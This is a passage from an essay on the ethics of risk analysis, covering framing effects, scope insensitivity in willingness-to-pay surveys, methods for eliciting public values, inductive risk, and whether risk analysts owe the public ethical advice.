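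The safer programme costs an extra $43 million and prevents 70 more casualties, or about $614,000 for each. An analyst recording what the public would pay to prevent a casualty could therefore have reported that most people would pay more than $614,000 or that hardly anybody would, depending on whether the analyst asked them to choose a programme or fill in a number. Slovic and his colleagues suggest that people who are choosing look for a good reason, and saving more lives is an excellent one, whereas people who are filling in a number calculate. They don't claim that choices show what people really want and that prices distort it. Willingness to pay is a pricing method, so an economist who uses it needs a further argument for preferring its results.

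### The same deaths in different words

A preference reversal comes from changing how people are asked to respond. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) kept the form of response the same and changed how the options were described. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read that 200 people would be saved under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

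Both groups appear to have had the same options, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. But 72% of those who read about lives saved chose the certain outcome over the gamble, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths.

The result has held up well. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 36 samples, for a project called Many Labs, and found the same effect at roughly half its original size. Its meaning is more disputed. David Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better in the first version than in the second. In his experiment the effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200". If he is right, some of the original respondents had consistent preferences but understood the words differently from the researchers.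 An analyst who used the original wording could then mistake a difference in how people read the options for a difference in their attitudes to risk.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

William Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked people what they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Economists use "contingent valuation" to mean surveying people about what they would pay in an imaginary market. The average answer was $80 in the group asked about 2,000 birds a year, $78 in the group asked about 20,000 and $88 in the group asked about 200,000. The amount per bird therefore fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

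Michael Hanemann and other defenders of such surveys replied that the design hid the difference. Respondents also read that the birds made up much less than 1%, less than 1%, or about 2% of the population, and these all sound like small amounts. This is a fair criticism of that survey, but Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, collects examples of the same pattern from many other surveys. In a large survey by Daniel McFadden, people offered only 57% more to protect 57 wilderness areas than to protect one.

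Baron also cites a British team led by Michael Jones-Lee, which asked about car safety devices. On average people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of a road injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. Applied to a risk of death, that pattern would make the value of a statistical life depend on which cut in risk the analyst happened to ask about. If the smaller cut is worth $100 to people and the larger one $120, then

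$100 ÷ (4/100,000) = $2,500,000

$120 ÷ (12/100,000) = $1,000,000.

Kahneman and Jack Knetsch proposed that people who answer such questions are buying moral satisfaction. Giving $80 to help birds feels about equally good however many birds there are. Baron is not convinced that this is the whole explanation. People also neglect quantity when they rate a cause's importance without giving anything, and when they value a safety device for their own car, which isn't charity. A simpler possibility is that people judge how important that kind of thing is and pay little attention to how much of it the analyst has offered. Their answers would then reflect their basic values, but would be no use for working out a price per bird.

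### How bad is extinction?

Few risks are less familiar than human extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked respondents to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Respondents then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who choose the difference between the second and third think that extinction is uniquely bad, because it ends humanity's future as well as killing people.

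In the British sample, only 23% of those who read the plain version thought extinction uniquely bad. The share was 50% in a second group, which read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences: humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, but would have no future after extinction. It was 77% in a third group, which read that humanity, if it survived, would go on to a very long future far better than the present. An American sample showed a similar pattern.

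People who read about a wonderful future were answering a different question, because the researchers had told them what humanity would lose by going extinct. The jump to 77% suggests that people care how good the future will be, which is a coherent view. The rise from 23% to 50% is better evidence that people construct their preferences when asked. Respondents could have worked out almost everything in the reminder for themselves, but apparently many hadn't thought of it.

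An analyst could argue that 50% is the better figure because the people who gave it had considered more of what was at stake, but she chose what they should consider. She could just as accurately have reminded them of the billions who die in the smaller catastrophe, and might have got a lower number. Giving no reminder is also a choice, because people who see the plain version rely on whatever comes to mind first, which for most of them seems to be the immediate deaths.

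### What experience and better surveys can fix

Defenders of recording preferences can accept all these results and call for better measurement. Baron takes roughly this view. He agrees that people often have to guess, for example because they don't know how an oil spill affects sea otters, but he thinks they have underlying standards that analysts could measure given enough time. *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, by Mellers, Weber and colleagues, supports him with a study of how people compare apartments. Participants' preferences reversed when they rated apartments instead of choosing between them. The researchers could explain this by assuming that people changed the weights they put on features such as rent, or their strategy for combining features, while the value of each feature stayed the same. Still, an analyst who wants to know which apartment someone prefers also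 needs the weights.

The evidence that experience helps comes mainly from things people can buy, sell or try repeatedly. Slovic reports that two teams of economists finally eliminated preference reversals between gambles by using experimental markets where people made the same decisions many times, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Gregory and colleagues note that contingent valuation gives answers that roughly match market prices for goods that already have them.

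Better presentation can also help with small risks of death. Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham (2001), in *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, asked Americans what they would pay for a safer car. People who saw only numbers offered about as much for a small reduction in risk as for a larger one. Those shown the risk as coloured dots in a large field of dots offered amounts roughly in proportion to the reduction. This is encouraging for the water filter, but the respondents already knew a good deal about cars and crashes. The size of the number was the one thing they found difficult, and the dots helped them with that.

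Surveys have done worse at measuring preferences about nature. In 1993 a US government panel recommended that surveyors name a price and ask whether people would pay it, because that is more like shopping. When McFadden tried this for wilderness areas, people became slightly less sensitive to the number of areas. They would pay only about 34% more for 57 areas than for one, and less for three areas than for one of those three alone.

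Gregory and colleagues place goods on a line according to how much experience people have of buying them. Groceries are at one end, followed by appliances, cars and houses. Clean air, wilderness and endangered species are at the other end, where the link between value and money may not exist. No experiment can give people repeated experience of extinction, or harsh penalties for misjudging it. We also can't learn much about people's preferences on reactor accidents from success in recording their preferences on gambles and cars.

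Experience can change a preference as well as make it more stable. According to *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, people who live with an illness or disability usually rate life with it more highly than the general public does, although for mental illness the reverse may be true. Both groups may answer carefully, so an analyst who wants to record a single value for avoiding a disability has to decide whether to ask people who have lived with it or people who want to avoid it.

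### Building a value piece by piece

If people haven't formed a view, an analyst can help them to form one. Asking them what matters isn't enough. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* describes a survey of about 800 patients who rated the importance of various aims for the end of their lives. Living as long as possible had a median rating of 10 out of 10, and so did being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. These ratings wouldn't help a doctor who has to choose between longer life and comfort for an unconscious patient.

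Gregory and colleagues propose a method based on decision analysis, a set of techniques for breaking a hard choice into smaller judgements. They think survey designers should work like architects, who help people build a defensible value, rather than like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. Their example is a pollutant dumped into Lake Michigan. An analyst could influence the answer at each of the method's four steps.

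Technical experts describe the lake before and after the spill. The analyst then meets with three to ten groups of stakeholders, each with three to seven members, to work out why the damage matters to them. Dead fish on the beach might mean ugly scenery, lost genetic diversity and fewer fishing jobs. Each concern becomes a branch of a "value tree", which ends in measurable quantities, such as dead fish per acre of beach.

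The analyst chooses the groups and can leave out things they care about. Gregory and colleagues want her to be able to exclude legally irrelevant considerations, such as whether the polluter was a careless company that people detest. That may be right for a court, but the final figure then omits part of what people think. She can also affect the weights before anyone sets them. If she divides commerce into tourism, property and fishing but leaves scenery as a single item, people may give commerce more weight simply because it takes up more of the page. Balanced briefing papers would not reveal this, since every statement in them could be fair. A second analyst might well reveal it by building a tree with similar groups without seeing the first one.

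People score the possible levels of each kind of damage from 0 to 100, then weight the scales by saying how much the full range of one matters compared with the full range of another. The analyst checks the answers against each other. If someone thinks the worst outcome on scale A is twice as bad as the worst on B, and the worst on B is four times as bad as the worst on C, then the worst on A should be eight times as bad as the worst on C. If they say five times, they have to change at least one of their answers.

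An analyst can steer a respondent by asking, "Do you want to look at A again?" when the mistake could equally be in B. The choice of range can also bias the results, though less obviously. Baron reports that people's weights respond too little to the size of the range. Suppose someone gives dead fish a weight of 30 whether the scale runs to 400 fish per acre or to 4,000. Each fish then counts for 0.075 points on the first scale and 0.0075 on the second, so an analyst could increase the damages bill by using the shorter scale. Giving half the participants a different scale would reveal this problem immediately, but asking the same person again a month later on the same scale would not.

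The analyst adds up the weighted scores and converts the total into dollars. In principle, she needs only one item with a known dollar value. If losing a ton of fish costs a fishery $2,000 and counts for 4 points, then a point is worth $500, and damage of 900 points comes to $450,000. But if she starts from the fall in the price of holiday homes, and a point is worth $1,500 by that measure, the total is $1,350,000. Gregory and colleagues recommend converting at several places in the tree. Anyone who can see all the results can then check whether the analyst chose the total she preferred.

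**Testing the result.** Finally, the analyst varies the scores and weights to see which affect the total most. Different groups will usually arrive at different totals. She can then explore whether small changes acceptable to each group might bring the totals closer together. This could uncover a misunderstanding, or it could push tired participants into giving in. The best protection is to record each group's numbers before and after, with the reason for every change. A different interviewer could later check whether people still agree with their revised answers.

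Gregory and colleagues admit that every method of eliciting values affects those values, including their own method. They say its advantage is that outsiders can inspect the whole process, whereas nobody knows what a survey respondent had in mind when she answered "$80". This is plausible, but in 1992 nobody had yet used the method for contingent valuation. Later evidence that training can remove a known distortion is thin. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* reports on the training of only two people, both managers of oyster habitats who already knew about oysters. After the training, their weights showed no sign of the bias towards the most important attribute, which Tversky, Sattath and Slovic had found in choices about road safety.

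Some people also refuse to make the trade-offs. *Reasoning in the valuation of health‐related quality of life* describes a pilot study in which groups discussed how much different aspects of health should count. One group would not set weights, and another preferred to make them equal. Gregory (2002), in *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions*, notes that people may find such a request offensive, for example when it seems to put a price on children's health. If an analyst keeps pressing for a number, people may give one just to be polite, even if it doesn't reflect a preference.

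### The public value forum

In *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* (1990), Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel describe two "public value forums" they held with selected members of the West German public on the country's long-term energy supply. A forum combines a focus group with the kind of scoring and weighting that Gregory and colleagues describe. Experts supplied the factual estimates and participants supplied the values. Participants also judged the options intuitively, so the researchers could compare each person's intuitive judgement with the model's result based on that person's own weights.

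The two often conflicted. Participants were keen to resolve the conflicts and did so during the forum, moving towards more moderate options in the process. Keeney and colleagues took this as a sign that the method works. It at least shows that ordinary people can do this kind of demanding work, which sceptics of public involvement often doubt.

The move towards moderation is harder to interpret. Participants may have noticed that their first choice neglected something they cared about, which a forum is meant to help them do. But a model that adds up weighted scores also tends to favour compromises. Suppose one energy plan scores 100 on cost and 0 on safety, a second scores 0 and 100, and a third scores 60 on both. The third plan wins unless a person gives more than 60% of the weight to one of the two concerns. Such a model can't easily represent the view that safety comes first and that no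 saving can make up for a lack of it. If someone who holds that view changes her mind "to be consistent", she may be deferring to a formula that the analyst chose.

Using balanced materials would not reveal this, because the influence would come from the arithmetic. Repeating the forum with the same model might only produce the same shift. A better test would be to give a second group the same facts and discussion time but no model. If they also became more moderate, the discussion would be the more likely cause. If they didn't, the analysts would have to explain why anyone should trust the model over the discussion.

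Forums are also slow and expensive. Keeney and colleagues expected them to suit small groups of opinion leaders and representatives of interested parties better than large samples of the public. By the end, participants have thought about energy policy much more than their neighbours have, so their views are no longer typical of the public whose preferences the analyst wants to record. An analyst who says the neighbours would agree after going through the same process is predicting informed preferences that nobody has surveyed.

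### Deliberation alongside analysis

The US National Research Council's 1996 report, *Understanding Risk*, proposes a looser approach in which officials, scientists and affected people discuss a risk throughout the analysis, not just at the end. They first define the problem together, then decide which options and possible harms to study. Analysts gather and summarise the evidence, and the group can ask them for more at any stage.

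The council insisted on both analysis and discussion because each goes wrong without the other. In 1989 the US government agreed to clean up the Hanford nuclear weapons site in Washington state by 2018, because 30 years seemed reasonable. The agreement included a deadline for removing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, from the groundwater, although no existing technology could do it. The negotiators had agreed on what they wanted, but they also needed someone to tell them it wasn't possible.

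But according to the council, any technical method that reduces a risk to a single number includes value judgments about whether future harm counts for less than present harm, whether children deserve extra protection, and how to weigh wildlife against jobs. The council recommends that participants agree in advance which of these methods analysts will use and for what purpose. Participants should then be able to question the analysts and ask them to redo the calculation with different assumptions.

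This gives participants more protection than a good briefing paper would, although an analyst still has opportunities to steer:

| Stage | How an analyst could steer | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Ask where to put a waste site, and not whether to produce the waste | Participants who can change the question |
| Choosing options | Offer one sensible plan between two absurd ones | Outsiders who can add options |
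| Gathering evidence | Study costs closely and harms briefly | Balanced materials, with critics from each side |
| Summarising | Hide a contested value inside a complicated model | A repeat of the calculation with other values |

Balanced materials are most useful in the third row. But a briefing can compare two nuclear waste sites fairly and still omit the option of producing less waste.

The process also depends on someone having time to listen. Gregory (2017), in *The Troubling Logic of Inclusivity in Environmental Consultations*, looks at large public consultations in North America that invite everybody and give each speaker 10 to 15 minutes. Speakers tend to present a single interest, so an angler, for example, talks about fish and leaves out his views on jobs. Officials end up with a mass of material that nobody can weigh systematically. After hearings on the Northern Gateway oil pipeline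 in Canada, people waited for months while staff assembled 209 recommendations in private. Gregory argues that decision makers can then apply their own values and describe the result as what the public said. He would rather let participants weight their own concerns and revise them after hearing others.

If the analyst asks people again after six months and gets the same answers, their views are stable, but even in a good process they may have been steered into those views and may sincerely repeat the reasons they heard. It would be more informative to have two teams with opposing sympathies run the process separately, with participants drawn at random from the same town. If both groups ended up wanting the filter, the town could be fairly confident that neither team had steered its group into wanting it. If the groups disagreed, an honest report would include both answers and the point at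 which they diverged.

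## Is risk analysis a branch of ethics, and does that create a duty to advise?

People who answer a survey or join a forum usually start from an analyst's estimate of the risk, such as the 1 in 10,000 for the water filter. Analysts make value judgements when they produce such estimates, before they ask anybody about preferences. Risk analysis therefore contains a lot of ethics, and someone could call it a branch of ethics, but it takes several more steps of argument to show that analysts owe the public ethical advice as well as numbers.

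### Safer per ton, more dangerous per miner

Whether coal mining became safer between 1950 and 1970 depends on how one measures risk. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, report that accidental deaths per ton of coal fell a great deal, while accidental deaths per employee rose slightly. In an invented example, 10,000 miners dig 10 million tons a year and 20 of them die. Better machines then allow 5,000 miners to dig the same amount, and 11 die. Deaths per million tons have fallen from 2 to 1.1, but deaths per thousand miners have risen from 2 to 2.2.

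A government that needs a certain amount of coal has reason to measure mining risk in deaths per ton, and a union leader has reason to measure it in deaths per miner. Both calculations are correct. Which one an analyst should use depends on whose safety the analysis is supposed to be about, so more accident data wouldn't settle the choice.

The coal case doesn't support a conclusion as strong as Kunreuther and Slovic's, that there is no such thing as "real" or "objective" risk. The analyst chooses which question to ask, but the deaths and the tons are facts, and she can get the answer wrong. Reporting both figures would solve the problem here, but an assessment involves so many such choices that nobody would read a report containing every alternative.

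Rozell (2020), in *Dangerous Science*, goes through an assessment stage by stage to show where these choices arise. Analysts have to pick a topic, and they tend to pick hazards that are fresh in people's minds, so interest in meteorites revives after a near miss. They have to decide whether to include animals or people not yet born. They also have to choose a unit, such as lives or years of life. A programme that saves 100 old people with 8 years left to live saves more lives than one that saves 40 children with 70 years left, but it saves only 800 years of life against 2,800. Finally, they have to decide how to word the result. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, the World Health Organization estimated that the lifetime risk of thyroid cancer for baby girls living nearby had risen from about 0.75% to 1.25%. Some news reports called this a 70% increase and others an increase of 0.5%, meaning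 half a percentage point.

Not all of these judgements are ethical, though. Rozell defines values broadly, as conclusions on which reasonable people with the same data might disagree, so they include technical disputes. For example, the sizes of cholera epidemics may follow a pattern so dominated by rare, enormous outbreaks that they have no finite average. An analyst who uses an average anyway may badly misjudge the danger, but her mistake is statistical rather than moral. An assessment could therefore involve many values in Rozell's sense but little ethics.

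### How much evidence is enough?

Even the apparently technical question of whether a substance is harmful involves ethical judgment. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that scientists always risk being wrong when they accept a hypothesis, and that how sure they need to be depends on how bad the mistake would be. They should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

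A little algebra shows how it works. Let q be the probability that a town's water is harmful, M the badness of missing a real harm, and F the badness of a false alarm. On average, calling the water safe costs q × M and calling it harmful costs (1 − q) × F. So the analyst should call it safe only if

q × M < (1 − q) × F,

which rearranges to

q < F ÷ (F + M).

If missing a harm and raising a false alarm are equally bad, an analyst can call the water safe whenever the probability of harm is below 1/2. If missing a harm is 9 times as bad, the limit is 1/10, and if it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1/100. Two analysts who agree that the chance of harm is 5% can therefore disagree about whether to call the water safe, because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

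Scientists' default in such cases isn't neutral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), they generally treat false alarms as the worse mistake and put the burden of proof on whoever claims to have found an effect. This keeps errors out of textbooks. But an airline that suspects an engine defect should delay the flight without waiting for proof, and a regulator who waits for scientific proof that a new chemical is harmful will ignore tests that gave good grounds for suspicion.

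Douglas's *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* compares giving expert advice to shouting "Fire!" in a building. People can get hurt in the rush to leave, so nobody should shout it without good evidence, but waiting for certainty would be worse. Douglas thinks experts are always in something like this position, because other people will act on what they say. An expert who ignores the consequences of being wrong is reckless or negligent, just like anybody else.

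Her main example is estimating the effects of small doses of a chemical. Toxicologists usually have data only from high doses and must extend a line down to the low ones. They can draw it straight to zero, which implies that even a tiny dose carries a tiny risk, or assume a threshold below which the body's defences cope. There are biological reasons for both. The straight line generally protects public health better than the threshold does, but it is more likely to lead to needless regulation.

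Suppose that a contaminant kills 10% of laboratory animals in a year at a dose of 100 units, that people react as the animals do, and that the town's residents drink 0.1 units. The straight line gives a yearly risk of

10% × (0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

The filter's figure could have come from this. If there were a threshold at 1 unit, the risk would be zero and the filter would be worthless. An analyst who tells residents that "the real figure is 1 in 10,000" may think she is only correcting a mistake. But if her evidence fits both curves equally well, her choice of figure also reflects which error she would rather make.

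Douglas limits how experts may use their values. She accepts an indirect role, in which values affect how much evidence an expert demands, but rejects a direct role, in which values serve as evidence themselves. A toxicologist may warn a town early because an undetected poison would be worse than an unnecessary filter, but she must not conclude that the water is poisonous because she dislikes the factory upstream. One way to tell the roles apart is to check whether an expert changes her claims in response to new evidence even if her values stay the same, as she will if she is using those values properly.

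Reporting the 5% and letting somebody else decide what to do about it does not entirely remove the analyst's values. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, recalls a point the philosopher Richard Jeffrey made in reply to Rudner, that no agreed formula converts evidence into a probability, so an expert who settles on 5% and not 8% has also made a decision. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise extends Rudner's argument to other ways scientists report their results. But reporting a probability leaves much less room for the analyst's values, because a mayor who hears "5%" can apply her own view of the two mistakes, which she can't do if she only hears "safe".

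Cautious choices can also combine to produce a risk estimate that nobody would defend. If an analyst multiplies three estimates, and each errs on the safe side by a factor of 5, the final estimate will be 125 times too high. Kurtulmuş argues in *Science-Based Policymaking* that value-laden choices in different pieces of research can compound or cancel each other once policymakers combine them. He concludes that institutions have to check the whole body of evidence, because individual scientists can't do this by checking their own work.

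### Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it?

If a miner accepts a 1-in-1,000 risk of death for $10,000, and a mine owner imposes the same risk on a neighbour to make $10,000, the expected deaths and the money gained are the same in both cases. Most people would say that only the owner needs to justify what he did. *Risk Ethics* explains that expected utility doesn't distinguish between the two cases because it treats people only as places where gains and losses occur.

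Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that we can't draw the distinction by appealing to an unqualified right not to be put at risk. He finds the idea plausible at first, but driving to work puts other people at some risk, and so does almost everything else, so such a right would forbid ordinary life. He replaces it with two principles. Nobody may expose others to a risk of relevant harm without sufficient reason, but everyone also has a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. He therefore distinguishes risks that would threaten people's well-being too much if everybody could impose them freely from risks that would restrict people's freedom too much if the law banned them. Storing explosives in a terraced house is presumably a risk of the first kind, and careful driving is one of the second.

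This approach can also explain why people who escape harm may still have a complaint. Steigleder considers a workplace toxin that gives a quarter of the exposed men a severe lung disease. The philosopher Stephen Perry argues that such a risk does not itself harm a man whose body resists the toxin, since he was never going to fall ill. But Perry still thinks the employer may have violated the man's rights, because people have an interest in being secure from harm as well as in escaping it. If that is right, an employer who compensates only the sick hasn't met all his obligations.

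Consent is the most direct way to justify a risk, and officials who tried to do without it have had trouble. Kunreuther and Slovic report that in the 1980s, companies built only 6 of the 81 hazardous-waste facilities they had applied to build. Some US states took the decision away from local governments, which often led to lawsuits and frightened politicians up for re-election. A national workshop recommended instead that residents investigate a proposed facility, negotiate its terms and be free to refuse it. Kunreuther and Slovic cite evidence that this approach has helped. It doesn't fully solve the problem, since a town can vote yes while the people living next to the site vote no, and if every town refuses, the waste stays where it is.

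Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) proposes three steps for finding such problems. We can try them on a coal company that has a heap of mining waste above a village. Leaving the heap there exposes each of 500 villagers to a 1-in-10,000 risk of death a year, and moving it would cost the company $2 million a year. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per statistical life, the risk is valued at $1,420 a year for each villager, or $710,000 in total. A cost-benefit analyst would therefore leave the heap where it is.

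Hansson's method starts by sorting people into those exposed to the risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide about it. One person can have several of these roles. Here the villagers are exposed, the company's owners and customers benefit, and the owners and a government inspector decide.

The analyst then divides the groups more finely and looks for troubling combinations of roles. Villagers who work in the mine are exposed but earn wages. Retired villagers are exposed, get nothing and have no say. The owners benefit and decide, but live elsewhere.

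In the last step, the analyst examines these combinations in four ways. She weighs risks and benefits for each individual, and finds that a retired villager loses $1,420 worth of safety and gets nothing in return. She looks at how the risks and benefits are distributed, and asks whether the villagers are also poorer than the owners. She asks about rights, for example whether saving $2 million is enough reason to endanger people. And she asks about power, such as whether the villagers could sue, or afford to move. Hansson also wants analysts to consider the roles of experts and journalists at this stage, for example whether the company paid for the estimate of 1 in 10,000.

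None of this proves that the company should move the heap. It might instead pay the villagers or ask for their agreement. The last step is deliberation, and people who deliberate carefully could still disagree about how much a villager's lack of power should count. Hansson intends the method to supplement ordinary risk analysis, which seems right, because judging how serious the villagers' complaint is requires knowing the probability of a landslide.

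### Can one method serve every moral view?

Rozell (2018), in *The Ethical Foundations of Risk Analysis*, complains that risk analysts rarely make explicit the value systems behind their accepted methods. He criticises several ethical frameworks available to analysts, and wants them to admit the philosophical weaknesses of whichever they use so that the public will be more willing to accept their work. Public acceptance is an odd reason for honesty, because people might accept the work less once they knew about its values and weaknesses, and analysts ought to disclose them anyway.

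*Ethics, decision analysis, and public risk* appears to take the opposite view. It concludes that decision analysis is flexible enough for utilitarians, libertarians, egalitarians and people who think morality consists of duties, so critics should object to particular analyses rather than to the method. Shrader-Frechette defends cost-benefit analysis on similar grounds.

The two positions are closer than they look. *Ethics, decision analysis, and public risk* also grants that any specific analysis has many ethical implications built in, and that simply doing an analysis can have some. An analyst could give extra weight to the villagers, but the report the inspector receives will contain one set of weights, usually unstated. In practice, analysts have made little use of the method's flexibility. Hansson observed in 2004 that all the major variants of technological risk analysis used the same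 formal model, a version of expected utility. So Rozell's complaint can be fair even if the method could, in principle, serve everyone.

Whether risk analysis is a branch of ethics depends on which part of the work we mean. Ersdal and Aven divide decisions under uncertainty into questions of knowledge and questions of ethics. How many laboratory animals died is a question of knowledge, and whether the company may leave its heap above the village is a question of ethics. How sure to be before calling the water safe is partly a question of both. Risk assessment therefore seems to be a science that includes ethical choices, while advice about which risks are acceptable seems to be applied ethics. This doesn't mean that philosophers can do the toxicology or that toxicologists have been trained in ethics.

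### From values to a duty

The argument for a duty to advise goes like this:

1. Risk analysis contains value judgements.
2. Analysts can reason well about those judgements.
3. So analysts owe the public advice about them.

The coal figures and the two dose curves establish the first premise. But they mostly show that analysts choose what to count and how cautious to be, whereas the advisory stance is about what people should want. An analyst must decide how bad a false alarm is, but can do so without judging whether residents care too much about cancer.

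The second premise requires a view on moral expertise, which could mean more than one thing. An analyst might be good at spotting ethical questions, drawing distinctions and noticing when an argument fails. People can learn these skills, and others can check how well they use them. Or an analyst might be more likely than other people to reach the right moral conclusion, which would give the public reason to defer to her. This is much harder to show. Douglas thinks the public trusts scientists mainly because following their advice so often works. A toxicologist who says a well is safe will look wrong if people fall ill, but no later event will show that an analyst was wrong to say villagers should accept a risk for the good of the country.

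Analysts also don't seem much better prepared than the public to make moral judgements. Rozell notes that most engineering students in the United States take only a token ethics course, often one about business, and that students of the physical sciences frequently take none. Technical training doesn't protect people from being swayed by wording either. Kunreuther and Slovic describe an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. The share choosing radiation was 44% with one description of the odds and 18% with another, although the two were logically equivalent, and the effect was as strong among doctors as among other people. Better training could help with some of this. Analysts do have one advantage, because they know where the value judgements are. A resident with excellent moral judgement won't object to the straight line if she doesn't know that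 the analyst could have chosen a different curve.

Even if analysts had moral expertise, that alone wouldn't give them a duty to advise the public, because being good at something doesn't generally oblige people to advise others about it. A good cook, for example, has no duty to correct her neighbours' dinners. Analysts differ from the cook because the public relies on them and often pays them. Douglas bases experts' responsibilities partly on these benefits and partly on the ordinary duty to consider how one's actions may affect other people. But the duty she derives is to take care over the consequences of mistakes. It requires a toxicologist to think hard before she calls the water safe, but not to give her views on the good life.

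Disclosing a value is different from recommending it. An analyst discloses a value if she says, "I used the straight line because I think a missed poison is worse than a wasted filter. With a threshold, the filter would save nobody." She recommends it if she adds, "and you should think so too." The duty to disclose requires little more than the first premise. An analyst who keeps quiet about the choice of curve has settled an ethical question for the town without telling anyone, and even someone who believes that analysts should only record preferences has reason to object to that. A duty to recommend requires the more ambitious kind of moral expertise, or at least reason to think that the public would decide better with the recommendation than with the arguments alone. Anyone defending that duty must also answer the objection that unelected experts lack a mandate to steer people's aims.

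Analysts can also take a course between these two and raise an ethical question without answering it. If the coal company asks only about total costs, its analyst can point out that the retired villagers bear the risk and get nothing. This seems to count as a duty, because the company can't weigh a consideration nobody has mentioned, and mentioning one takes no special moral authority.

Analysts can fail in this duty by guessing too readily what their clients will tolerate. Stephen John, in *Speaking (Some) Truths to Power*, discusses reports that British scientists made no recommendations about lockdowns in January and February 2020. They apparently thought the government would never accept such a restriction on liberty. If the reports are right, the scientists deferred to a preference that ministers might have changed if they had heard the options.

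### Whose values should experts use?

An analyst who recommends nothing still has to draw one curve or the other, or decide how prominently to report both. If her own values shouldn't settle this, someone else's must, and the philosopher S. Andrew Schroeder proposes that scientists get these values from the public. This fits the democratic case for recording preferences, and a toxicologist in a cautious town would then use cautious methods. But majorities can neglect minorities. Most residents of a town might eat fish from the local river once a month, while a small immigrant community eats it every day. If the majority's priorities determine how much evidence of contamination is enough, the people who eat the most fish may get the least protection. Smith (2024), in *Science Policy Advising and Political Legitimacy*, warns that accounts based on democratic values can marginalise minorities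 in this way unless their defenders specify them more fully.

Wendy Parker suggests that the users of research give scientists a brief that includes how the users view different kinds of error. A flood agency might say it would much prefer a false alarm to a missed flood. This is more practical than surveying a whole country, and it suits research with a clear client. It works less well when the client is a coal company and the people in danger are villagers.

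John would let experts keep their values. Governments would consult several panels, each combining facts and values in its own way, and politicians would choose between them. He calls this model "Weber's elephant", after the sociologist Max Weber and the fable of the blind men who each feel one part of the animal. His example, recounted by Bschir and Lohse (2025) in *On Elephants and Octopuses*, is the British vaccination committee that advised against vaccinating adolescents for COVID-19 in 2021. The committee relied on the medical principle of doing no harm and considered only the direct medical benefits to the adolescents. It left out the effects on transmission and the benefit of spending less time in isolation. John thinks ministers were entitled to reject the advice because they could reasonably weigh these things differently.

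Bschir and Lohse agree that advice can't be free of values, but they worry that politicians would hear too much conflicting advice and pick the panel that suited them. They want the experts to argue with each other first, so that a clinician can show a modeller what his model leaves out, and then to present several options with different priorities. John objects to mixing the panels because experts' values are bound up with the methods that make them competent, so experts who give up their values may lose some of their competence too. Bschir and Lohse reply that experts can expose each other's blind spots without agreeing on a single set of values. Their version would give ministers fewer and clearer options, but the experts would make part of the selection out of sight of ministers and the public.

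Winsberg thinks most of these proposals wrongly assume that people can write their values down and hand them over. He imagines a pedestrian who wants to cross the road in front of a truck and consults an expert on the speed of trucks. Telling the expert to "err on the side of my safety" doesn't help unless she knows by how much, because on any busy road the safest advice is never to cross. She would need to know how many times worse the pedestrian considers being hit than staying put, and real research involves many such comparisons at once.

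Winsberg's main case is a model of minimum alcohol prices in South Africa. The researchers estimated that a minimum of 10 rand per standard drink would prevent 20,585 deaths over twenty years. They divided drinkers into five groups by wealth. With ten groups, they could also have seen whether the policy made the poorest tenth poorer relative to the tenth above. Winsberg argues that researchers who care most about the very poor will want ten groups, while those who care most about saving lives may prefer five, because the extra detail could distract people from a good policy. (That last reason looks more like concealment than a legitimate use of values.) For the public to settle this one choice for the researchers, it would have to say how much poverty is worth how many lives, and how the answer changes over the years. Researchers can't easily reveal their own values either, because they don't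 know exactly how far their beliefs or their values guide such choices.

This is a good argument against expecting a perfect transfer of values, but analysts can often manage with a rough one. Winsberg allows that it helps to know if an adviser's values are wildly different from ours. Analysts can also vary their choices to see which ones matter. The South African researchers assumed that home-brewed alcohol would replace 30% of the drop in recorded drinking, then tried every figure from 0% to 100%. An analyst could do the same for the water filter. If the yearly risk is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 5,000, the filter prevents between half a death and two deaths a year in a town of 10,000. At $10 million per death, that is worth $5 million to $20 million, which exceeds the filter's $3 million cost throughout the range. If the curve has a threshold, however, the filter isn't worth its cost.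 So the analyst needs to ask residents about the curve, but not about everything they value.

Winsberg tentatively suggests that experts and members of the public make such choices together. He acknowledges that only the scientists whose values are in question can explain the science to the participants, and that it is unclear whose view would prevail if the two groups disagreed. The town could reduce the first problem by asking two toxicologists who favour different curves to explain the choice. To address the second, it would have to decide before the meeting whether the residents' answer binds the analyst or only goes into her report.

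## When the public and the experts disagree, what may an analyst correct?

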